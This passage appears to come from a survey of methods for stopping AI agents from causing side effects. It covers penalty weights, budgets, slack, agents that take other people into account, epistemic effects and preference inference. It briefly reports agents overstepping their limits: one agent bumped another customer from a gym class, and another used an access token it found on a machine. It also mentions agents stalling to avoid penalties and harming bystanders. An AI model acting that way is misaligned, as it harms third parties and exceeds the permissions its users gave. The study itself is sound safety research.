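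The weight can also stand in for an unstated limit on total change. Lindner and colleagues point out that β is then a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of change at which an agent free to make any change would choose to stay within the limit. In the first room, a robot with a weight between 2 and 20 breaks the egg and spares the vase, so its total change is 0.5. It would do the same if it were told to earn as much as possible with at most 0.5 of change.

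However, some limits on change have no equivalent penalty weight. Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a modest plan that earns a reward of 3 with 0.4 units of change, or follow a sweeping plan that earns 10 with 1 unit of change. With a limit of 0.5, the agent chooses the modest plan, but no penalty weight produces that choice. If the weight is above 10, the penalty exceeds the reward for both plans, so the agent does nothing. If the weight is below 10, the sweeping plan always leaves more reward after the penalty than the modest one. This happens when reward grows more than proportionally with change.

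### Tuning the weight

Since nobody can calculate the right weight in advance, the obvious procedure is to start with one so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against relying on this procedure, because a designer might lower the weight for a million steps while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach dangerous behaviour on the next step. In the example with the two plans, the agent goes straight from inaction to the sweeping plan as the weight falls past 10.

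Even when a safe range of weights exists, a designer who lowers the weight in large steps can miss it. Suppose going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 6, so the working range is 12 to 20. If the designer starts at 700 and keeps halving, the weight reaches 21.9, at which the robot won't make the omelette, and then 10.9, at which it breaks the vase. Smaller steps would find the range, but the designer doesn't know beforehand how small they must be. Overshooting in a simulator breaks only a simulated vase, but with a deployed agent the designer may learn that the weight was too low only after the damage.

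Lindner and colleagues add that other common ways of tuning such settings can skip over the range in the same way. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight during use to keep the rate of violations near a target the user chooses.

Armstrong and Levinstein are more concerned that there may be no safe range. If people can see that a powerful AI has done anything at all, the news might affect economic policy or the later development of AI. The AI would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the penalty's weight. They would rather exempt the intended effect from the penalty. In the kitchen example, this would remove the upper limit on β, but any harm that came through the exempted effect would go unpenalized.

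A learning agent can also get stuck in inaction when the penalty is very heavy. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for forbidden steps during training, calls this the "inaction trap". When the researchers trained agents on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run, while setups without a penalty kept making progress. An agent can easily avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. Agents consistently combined high success with almost no violations only when the researchers added credit for doing the right thing, demonstrations of compliant behaviour and annealing (gradually adjusting a setting during training). Because the penalty-only runs removed the reward completely, they don't show how large a penalty can be alongside a reward before the agent stops doing the task.

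A less extreme penalty may still prevent some useful work along with some harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could grant favours at the expense of an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps. The share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success also fell by 7 points. This penalty targeted harm to the absent team, so a penalty on all change could well prevent more useful work.

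The researchers also tested an automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier edits. Their results suggest that such feedback helps agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. The feedback gives the agent information about a particular effect, which a heavier penalty on every effect doesn't.

### Surroundings in which everything counts as a large change

The working range shrinks when ordinary actions have large and unpredictable consequences. In the first room, the range was 2 to 20. If any extra movement alters the weather enough to add 4 to the measured change, making the omelette counts as 4.5, so the weight must be below 10/4.5, or about 2.2. The lower limit stays at 2 if both routes past the vase alter the weather equally. The width of the range therefore falls from 18 to about 0.2, and the range disappears if movement adds 4.5. In a chaotic world, the two routes would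 also alter the weather by different amounts, and that difference could easily outweigh the effect on the vase.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions have chaotic effects, a heavy penalty does little harm, because the agent rarely needs those actions. A heavy penalty is harder to use when the surroundings are sensitive to typical actions.

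This problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. An agent with a crude model of the atmosphere would predict the same weather whether or not it moved, so its measured change would be small. An agent with a powerful physics engine would predict many more differences and calculate a larger penalty for the same step. A penalty weight that suited one version of an agent could therefore stop the next from acting. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's predictions, since it needs them to avoid side effects.

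One reply is to describe the world with coarser variables. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can work with total sales instead of modelling every customer, so small disturbances to individual customers mostly cancel out. Lindner and colleagues argue that chaos can still affect coarse variables, such as whether it rains in a particular city on a particular day. They add that an advanced agent might do better by changing how it represents the world, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse the description is.

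Another reply is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. If the AI can't foresee the effect of the apricots, Alice's chance of winning is about the same whichever breakfast it serves, so the penalty is close to zero.

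This works because the AI's knowledge is limited, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge: the harder an outcome is to predict, the closer the two probabilities are. An AI that could foresee the voter's reaction would find that the apricots raised Alice's chance from about 50% to nearly 100%. It may be right to count that as a large effect if the AI chose the apricots to get her elected, but the same AI would also find large foreseeable effects in many harmless choices. Comparing probabilities excludes changes the AI can't predict, but the designer still has to decide which predictable changes matter.

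### Budgets and hard constraints

A designer who has a limit in mind could state it directly as a fixed budget of change. Lindner and colleagues call constraints a natural way to express some common safety problems. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to convert between change and reward, and the agent can be led to choose the modest plan that no penalty weight could make it choose.

But a budget doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. In the room where going round the vase loses the robot 12, a robot with a budget of 0.5 would use it all to break the vase, which avoids that loss, and would have nothing left for making the omelette, which earns 10. With a budget of 1, it would do both. It would break the vase even in the first room, where going round loses it only 1, because changes within the budget aren't penalised, whereas a weight at least penalises every unit of change.

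A hard constraint names particular things that the agent may not alter, whatever it could gain. If the vase is off limits, the robot walks round it at a cost of 1 or of 12 and remains free to break the egg. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh developed a method of this kind, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe as follows:

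1. The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that leaves them all alone.
2. If it finds one, it carries it out.
3. If it finds none, it asks a person which features it may change, and plans again.

A later version checks whether side effects are unavoidable, and if they are, the agent stops. Stopping makes sense when the locked feature is a person's safety, but less so when the only route to the goal crosses a rug, since most people would accept a dirty rug. A hard constraint also protects only the features that the agent's description of the world includes.

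### Putting the task first and allowing a stated loss

Saisubramanian and colleagues start from the amount of task performance the user is willing to give up. They introduced the method in a three-page paper, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), and followed it with a longer one, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). The agent has two objectives in a fixed order, with its task first and the reduction of side effects second. A number called the slack, δ, limits how much of the first it may sacrifice for the second:

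V*(s₀) − Vᵖ(s₀) ≤ δ

V*(s₀) is the most task reward the agent can expect from its starting state, and Vᵖ(s₀) is what it can expect from the policy it follows. Among the policies that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one with the smallest penalty for side effects. The agent learns the penalty model from human feedback or trial runs, so the penalty covers effects people dislike rather than change in general.

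Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for not using a weight. They want the task to take priority. The two objectives may also have different units, such as minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Finally, a weighted sum needs careful tuning and doesn't guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

The algorithm for estimating the slack calculates the best possible task reward, removes every action that causes a side effect, and calculates it again. The difference is the least reward the agent must give up to avoid side effects completely. If the agent can no longer finish the task, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a number instead.

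One of their test worlds involves driving through puddles. Crossing a square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed brings a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. On an illustrative trip of 20 squares, three with puddles, driving fast all the way costs 20 and slowing down for the puddles costs 23, ignoring discounting. The slack is therefore 3, or 15% of the cost of the fast trip. With a slack of 1, the agent could slow down for one puddle and would choose one with a pedestrian nearby.

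In the other test world, an agent pushes a box across a floor where some surfaces are easy to dirty. The researchers used five versions of each world, on 15-by-15 grids, and averaged the results over 100 trials. They compared an agent using their method with three others: one that knew every side effect in advance, one that ignored side effects, and one with a weighted penalty based on relative reachability.

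When side effects were avoidable, two kinds of feedback reduced them significantly after 500 questions to a simulated person. The slack was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. The researchers then gave the agent between 40% and 100% of the estimated slack. With more slack, the penalty for side effects tended to fall, while the cost of the task rose only slightly. When every route for the box had side effects, they set the slack at 15% of the expected cost, and the agent could only reduce the damage.

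The weighted penalty did poorly however much feedback the agent received, but the comparison is inconclusive. Saisubramanian and colleagues had to modify the penalty method to fit their setting, and they tried only weights from 0.1 to 0.9. When they gave it a perfect model of side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to the agent that knew everything in advance, so its poor results came at least partly from errors in the learned model. Their own method also did worse when the agent's description of the world left out the floor surface or the puddles.

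Slack is easier than a weight to discuss with a user, because "up to 15% slower" has a plain meaning, but the user still has to choose the amount. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), from another area of machine learning, notes that ranking objectives avoids arbitrary weights but introduces a tolerance threshold, and that some sets of objectives may have no natural ranking.

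The agent also uses up its slack even when the benefit is small. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which a slack of 50% removes all side effects and a slack of 25% leaves a penalty of 3. An agent with the larger slack will give up another quarter of its task performance to remove that penalty, which many users would not think worthwhile. An agent with a weighted penalty would compare the lost performance with the reduction in side effects, and might stop earlier.

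Because the method puts the task first, it is also unsuitable for severe harm, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of side effects. If avoiding a pedestrian would delay the car by more than the slack allows, the agent has to drive on. A designer could combine the approaches by using a hard constraint for injury and slack for dirty rugs and splashed coats, but only if someone has already decided which effects belong in each group.

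## Counting the interests of other people and agents

The deviation measures described so far score what the agent itself could still do. They protect other people only where those people need the same things as the agent and can access them in the same way. Suppose a robot borrows the only key to a storeroom, fetches a box, locks the door and drives off with the key. Nobody else can now use the storeroom, but the robot could still open the door or return the key. It has not lost access to any state, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of zero.

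In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object, but shorter agents may not be able to reach it.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. In their setting the agent completes its task, and then other people use the same place according to their own fixed habits. While the agent is working, it receives α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), its ordinary task reward multiplied by a constant. When it finishes in state s′, it receives

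α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where γ is the discount factor and F(s′) estimates how well others will do from s′ onwards. The constants α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

To calculate F, the agent needs a list of value functions. Each value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The list might represent five flatmates who are equally likely to use the kitchen next, or five guesses about what one flatmate wants to cook. Alamdari and colleagues consider three ways of combining the values:

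- The expected value, Σ P(V) · V(s′), weights each value by its probability.
- The worst case is the lowest V(s′) with a probability above zero. A need that almost certainly won't arise can therefore decide what the agent does.
- The losses-only rule, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were in the starting state s₀. Because it uses the starting-state baseline, it can also reward interference.

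If the designer can tell people apart, each person i can have a separate coefficient αᵢ, and F becomes a weighted sum over people. In an earlier version of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also gave a worst-off rule, which depends only on the person with the lowest αᵢ × expected value. Under this rule, a larger αᵢ makes a person look worse off when values are negative, as with time lost, so the agent helps them more. Oddly, it has the opposite effect when values are positive.

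The agent might also avoid finishing, because F only enters the reward at the end. If it has left the kitchen in a terrible state, it can put off the penalty indefinitely by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting, an optimal agent will finish when it can, because the negative rewards from working forever would add up to more than any penalty. They don't claim that this holds in general.

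### Two people and one key

The choice of rule can change what the agent does even when nobody disputes the facts. In this illustration, which does not come from the papers, the robot has finished with the storeroom key and can leave it in any of three places with no extra effort. Ana and Ben will each need it once, and the table gives their walks in minutes. The last column counts any shortened walk at its original length.

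| Where the robot leaves the key | Ana | Ben | Sum | Longer walk | Sum, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's desk | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| The hook where it found the key | 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| The stairwell | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 14 |

Ana's desk is best under the sum, the stairwell under the worst-off rule, and the hook under the losses-only rule. Weights can also change the answer. If Ben's minutes count double, the totals are 19, 19 and 18, so the stairwell is best under the weighted sum too.

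*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) mentions two more options. A generalised Gini rule gives more weight to people with lower expected returns, which is a compromise between the sum and the worst-off rule. A voting method could instead combine the values of people within a group.

All these sums and comparisons require a common scale. If someone recorded Ana's walks in seconds and Ben's in minutes, both the sum and the worst-off rule would choose Ana's desk. Walking times are easy to convert, but there is no agreed way to convert between one person's annoyance and another's. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this as a general problem and say that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

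### What considerate agents did in tests

Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-value rule in a simulated kitchen, where every action carries a penalty of 1. They compared it with an agent that had only its task reward and one that considered future tasks but assumed it would do them itself. The latter uses the future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues, without the comparison to a baseline. The table shows how each agent affected the next cook.

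| Scenario | Task reward only | Agent's own future abilities | Next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | Cannot cook | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | Cannot cook | Cannot cook | Unaffected |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | Cannot cook | 1 step slower | Unaffected |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | Unaffected | 2 steps faster | 2 steps faster |

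In the peanut scenario, the agent that imagined itself as the next cook spent one step wiping down the kitchen, which would have been enough for an agent without allergies. Only the agent that considered the real next cook spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen. In the salt scenario, the tall agent that considered only itself put the shaker on the top shelf.

More concern for others did not always produce a better total. In a world where agents need a shared key to enter a factory and build a box, an agent with α₂ = 0 left with the key, so the next agent could not build anything. With a small positive α₂, it returned the key. With a large α₂, it carried extra materials to the factory for its successor, which took more effort than it saved the successor.

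In another test, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the long way. The fence was worth 50 points only with the higher coefficient, because the third agent's trespass would then count as a loss of 200 points instead of 20.

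In most of these experiments the agent knew exactly what the others wanted, so the results show what the formula does with correct information. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer could get the distribution by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not test any of these. They also warn that a wrong distribution could lead the agent to do harm, and that someone could deliberately set a coefficient to make the agent obstruct a person.

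### Keeping other agents' goals and plans possible

Klassen and colleagues apply the same idea to planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions instead of learning from rewards. They say a plan has a goal side effect if it makes a goal unachievable for another agent that could have achieved it before. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's existing way of reaching its goal no longer works, even if another way would. Preserving the existing way saves people from having to replan.

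The program receives a list of goals, each with a weight and the agents who may pursue it. It then looks for a plan that completes its own task while keeping the total weight of the goals it blocks as low as possible. The weights can represent how likely each goal is to be pursued, or how much it matters that someone stays free to choose it.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. It can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. Ordinary planning blocked all three animal goals. Minimising the number of changed facts reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. A plan chosen to preserve the animals' goals blocked only one.

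Klassen and colleagues tested 12 problems, and the goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in the other 11. In one floor-painting problem, minimising changes reduced the number of changed facts from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. A smaller change to the world can therefore be worse for the people in it. Preserving existing plans was harder than preserving goals, and in four problems the method disrupted as many plans as ordinary planning did.

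The protection slowed planning in the truck problem from half a second to 38 seconds. The method also covers only the next goal someone will pursue, not a series of goals, and it assumes nobody else acts while the agent is working. Klassen and colleagues add that an agent preserving the listed goals could disrupt the environment further and block goals that nobody listed.

### Changing what people know

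An agent can also harm someone by changing what they know or believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such a change an epistemic side effect if it was not part of the agent's objective. They distinguish false beliefs, ignorance and harmful true beliefs. If an agent eats the cake in the fridge, the cake's owner still expects to have some after dinner. If it moves files without telling anyone, the files' owners no longer know where they are. A true belief can do harm if it is incomplete, as when an assistant tells someone that the shops are open but not that there is a pandemic.

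To include these effects, Klassen and colleagues replace V(s′) in the reward with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. The state determines where the plates are, and h determines where the person will look for them.

A test of this idea used another simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks and a person comes in afterwards. The person cannot see into closed cupboards and did not watch the robot. One comparison agent ignored the person, and another considered the person but assumed that the person could see everything. The table shows how much reward the person lost.

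| Experiment | Ignores the person | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person wants dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the person wants utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: a sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: an open cupboard reveals expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

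In experiment B, the agent that assumed the person could see everything moved all the items to the cupboard nearest the person, which would have helped if the person had known about it. The agent that considered the person's observations took extra steps to put each item back where the person expected it. In experiment D, this second agent walked round the warning sign instead of knocking it over.

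Experiment E exposes a weakness in the reward. The person doesn't know that the food has expired and will eat it if they see it, so the robot closes the cupboard. This counts as a complete success, although most people would rather the robot threw the food away or warned them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula penalizes a false or missing belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. They also wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. They leave open which epistemic effects an agent should avoid when there are many people whose objectives conflict.

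### An agent that imagines itself in someone else's position

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to manage without information about what others want. Their agent learns how much it could obtain under a set of random goals, as in attainable utility preservation. Before acting, it makes two comparisons with doing nothing for one step:

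1. From its own position, how much would the action reduce what it could obtain? The average loss becomes a penalty, and gains don't count.
2. If it stood where the other agent stands, how much would the action change what it could obtain? The average change, up or down, is added to its reward.

The test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. Vats may stand in its way, and it can smash them, which is irreversible. A person trapped in a vat can collect only the reward available on one square, so freeing them increases the reward the agent could collect if it were in their place.

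Tong and colleagues tried six layouts and removed each term in turn. Three of the results show what the terms do.

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With the penalty | With the other's position | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: share of vats left whole | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Person trapped off the route: share rescued | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Empty vats in a C-shaped layout: share left whole | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |

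With the penalty alone, the agent protected the vats but left the person inside. The term for the other's position led it to rescue the person. Tong and colleagues report that the full method avoids side effects in all six layouts, but in the C-shaped one it still broke a third of the empty vats on average.

The method's main assumption is that others would experience the world much as the agent does. They may have different tasks, but the agent judges their prospects from its own experience. This works when the harm is being trapped in a vat, which the agent can experience during training. But an agent without allergies would probably fail the peanut test, because nothing in its experience makes a contaminated kitchen dangerous. The test worlds also contain at most one other agent, who never moves, so the agent never has to choose between people. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the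 environment is insufficiently complex.

### Whose options count

These methods have led to disagreement about whether a definition of "no effect" can be neutral. One view is that it cannot, because every measure has to specify whose options count and by how much. Alamdari and colleagues observe that an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another, and they mention a deer that wants to eat a vegetable garden. A designer may want the agent to fence the deer out, but that requires deciding that the deer's options count for less than the gardener's.

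According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the right way to add up people's power depends on the incentives one wants to give the agent. The paper adopts the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the total.

The opposing view is that an agent can protect most people by preserving many varied options, without anyone deciding whose options they are. This extends Turner and colleagues' argument for attainable utility preservation, that an agent still able to pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises that argument for an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay. If that objective includes other people's interests, the agent protects them too.

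The kitchen results give this view some support. An agent that considered only its own future abilities left the next cook no worse off in two of the four scenarios and only slightly worse off in a third. Spoiled food is useless to everyone, so it makes little difference whose options the agent considered. But four scenarios designed to show differences can't establish how often this happens elsewhere. The range of goals must also be chosen, and Krakovna and colleagues leave open which future tasks their bonus should cover.

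A contested resource is a harder test. Suppose a gym class has one place left. Ana asks her agent to book it, but Ben wants it too. The agent could still cancel after booking, so a measure of its own options would show little or no loss. If the measure instead covers Ana's and Ben's options under a thousand random goals each, and the class matters equally often to both, then taking the place from Ben counts the same as taking it from Ana. Adding more goals makes the estimate more precise but leaves the two losses equal.

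Alamdari and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure. Two agents work at the same time and share one key.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use it first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

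Returning the key makes the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so almost any concern for others is enough for the first agent to return it. But whichever agent goes first, the total is −58 and the one who waits ends with −33, the lower of the two results. The sum and worst-off rules therefore rank the two orders equally, and who waits depends only on the coefficient.

A baseline can break such a tie, though not neutrally. If Ben would have booked the last place at noon, he is in the class under the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for displacing him. If Ana would have booked it herself that morning, there is no penalty. The measure therefore favours whoever would have booked first. The Pigou–Dalton principle would instead favour whichever of them already has less power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of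 Long-Term Human Power*, cover a wide variety of possible human goals, in line with the case for varied options, but they still had to choose how much inequality aversion to build into their total.

Without a rule for breaking ties between people's interests, an agent follows its task reward, which comes from its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one person in simulated worlds shared with a bystander. The bystander lost agency in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. An agent can therefore preserve or even widen its user's options while reducing someone else's.

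Preserving varied options is a sensible default for things that everyone can go on using, such as a clean kitchen or a returned key, but it doesn't determine who should get the last place in a class. Gyms usually give it to whoever joined the waiting list first. Andrew's agent overrode that rule when it removed another customer, and none of the formulas for combining people's interests includes that rule.

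## Inferring the limits nobody wrote down

The gym gives places to people in the order they joined the list. This rule is a background norm, a limit that people assume without stating when they give a task. Andrew didn't mention it to his agent, and he wouldn't have needed to tell a human assistant either. A general penalty on change can only approximate such norms. An agent might instead infer them from how people have left their surroundings, ask about them, rely on custom as an employee does, or follow rules its developer has written down.

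### What an unbroken vase is evidence of

The unbroken vase in Alice's room was evidence that she wanted it intact. Shah and colleagues turned this kind of inference into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot sees only the room's current state, s₀.

1. The designer describes the room by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and the robot assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · f(s). The weights θ are unknown.
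2. For any guess at θ, the robot predicts how Alice would have behaved. It assumes she chose almost at random between options she valued about equally, and nearly always took the best option when it was much better than the rest.
3. The robot considers every past that could have ended in s₀ and adds up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ).
4. It looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable, starting from a mild assumption that weights are small.
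5. It adds the result to the task it was given: θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_task.

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose she can cross the room by five equally short routes, three of which run over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives one crossing with a probability of 0.4. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3, she is e⁻³, or about 0.05, times as likely to take a given route over the vase as a given route past it. The vase then survives with a probability of 2 / (2 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.93. An intact vase is therefore about 2.3 times as probable if Alice cares about it. If it is still intact after ten separate crossings, the ratio is more than 4,000 to one.

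A carpet looks the same whether or not she has walked on it, so the room gives almost no evidence of what she thinks about carpets. The method can therefore distinguish things the robot may disturb from things it should leave alone, which a penalty on all change cannot do.

Shah and colleagues compared the method with three other agents in small grid worlds.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for differing from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
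|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery, with a reward for keeping it running | Succeeds | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Succeeds |
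| The same train, with no reward for keeping it running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase that Alice never had a reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the agent penalized for changes from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The inference method gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it helped explain the state of the room.

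The apple test goes beyond side effects. The robot found two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The method failed in the last test because nothing Alice might reasonably have done would have broken the vase. The vase survives with a probability close to 1 whether or not she cares about it, so its survival is not evidence that she does. The robot then walked through the vase on the way to a different door. It did better when it didn't know where Alice had started and treated every starting position as equally likely. Some of her possible routes then passed the vase, and the robot learned to go round it.

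The robot also had a good deal of help in these worlds. It knew exactly how the world worked, and its designers had already included the number of broken vases among the features. If they had not thought of vases, the robot could not have learned that Alice wanted one intact. Relative reachability also requires knowing how the world works, but it does not need a list of features. Shah and colleagues call both of their assumptions unrealistic and present the experiments as a proof of concept.

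David Lindner, Rohin Shah, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan removed much of this help in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). No program can list every possible past of a large environment, so they trained neural networks to work backwards from a state to the actions and earlier states that probably led to it. Another network learned the features, so nobody had to write them by hand. In simulations of moving robots, the method could reproduce a skill from a single state of a robot performing it, so the inference can work outside a small grid. However, the robot experiments tested whether an agent could learn what to do, which makes them weaker evidence that it would learn what to leave alone.

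### When the present state is misleading

The inference treats the state as the product of what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes this explicit by modeling the state as if a person had chosen it from all possible states. In that paper's example, people can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet. An unworn carpet would suggest that they prefer to keep off it, although the carpet might also be new.

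To allow for this, the robot needs to know how long people have been acting in the place. Shah and colleagues varied how long the robot assumed this was. When it assumed too short a time, it learned little, since one or two actions could have served many purposes. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid, because the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice protects it. But it misjudged what she wanted done, because it inferred that someone who had picked only two apples in 100 steps could not have wanted apples very much.

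Some features of an environment are accidental and don't show what anyone wants. An old dataset on a shared server looks the same whether a student needs it or everyone has forgotten it. The access token that Crane's agent found was also part of the environment's state, but its presence on the machine was no evidence that he wanted an agent to use it. A robot that infers from an unbroken vase that people want the vase intact might also infer from an unlocked door that it has permission to enter.

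A state can also result from a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that infers a person's beliefs and biases together with their preferences. If people can hold false beliefs, a few observed actions often fit several explanations. For example, a group may keep its files in an awkward folder because it likes them there, or because nobody knows of a better one. The method can estimate how plausible each explanation is, but choosing between them usually requires more evidence.

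Unwritten limits are also harder to infer in places that change quickly. The robot could ignore the toy train's position because it knew how the train moved. On a busy server, dozens of programs create and delete files, and an agent would need a model of each program to work out which files people had deliberately kept. People also value some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of what people do, so an agent would not infer from their behaviour that they want it there.

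Finally, the inferred preferences tend to conflict with any new task, because they mostly favour the present state and a task is meant to change something. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the task reward and tuned their relative weight, λ, so the designer has another weight to choose. They suggest separating the task Alice was pursuing, such as walking to the black door, from the conditions she respected on the way, such as not breaking vases, and keeping only the conditions. Alternatively, the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

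### Which question to ask

An agent can ask whether it may change something, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object in a building. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied which questions are worth asking. Their agent sorts features into those it may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones unchanged unless someone tells it that it may change them.

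Suppose a robot has to deliver a box. It is allowed to change its own position but must not touch a vase. It is unsure whether it may dirty a rug, leave a door open or move a plant. Using made-up numbers, the best plan that changes none of the three is worth 10. Dirtying the rug by crossing it raises the value to 16, leaving the door open raises it to 13, and moving the plant raises it to 11. The robot gains nothing by combining these plans.

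If the robot asks nothing, it takes the plan worth 10. At worst, the owner would have let it cross the rug, and the robot gets 6 less than it would have if it had known all the answers. This shortfall is its regret. The table gives the largest regret that could remain after one question.

| Question | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | The rug was allowed | 6 |
| May I dirty the rug? | The answer is no, but the open door was allowed | 3 |
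| May I leave the door open? | The answer is no, but the rug was allowed | 6 |
| May I move the plant? | The answer is no, but the rug was allowed | 6 |

The robot should ask about the rug first. If the answer is yes, it gains nothing by asking about the door or the plant and can start work. If the answer is no, it should ask about the door, which reduces the largest regret to 1. It should then ask about the plant only if interrupting a person counts for less than 1 on the same scale. The robot never needs to ask about a rug on another floor, because no useful plan would dirty it.

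This rule is based only on the worst case, not on how likely each answer is. Suppose the owner allows dirty rugs 5% of the time and open doors 80% of the time, and the robot may ask only one question. Asking about the rug gains 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 on average, while asking about the door gains 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A designer who has reliable probabilities should use them. The worst-case rule is still useful because an agent in a new place usually has no reliable probabilities.

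*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) studied a related problem in which a program asks about the reward itself. It compared policies that minimise the largest possible regret with policies that maximise the worst possible outcome. The regret-minimising policies came much closer to the best achievable result but took much longer to compute. The program didn't need to recalculate its regret after every answer, because it could pick questions by a simpler rule and use the regret only to decide when to stop asking.

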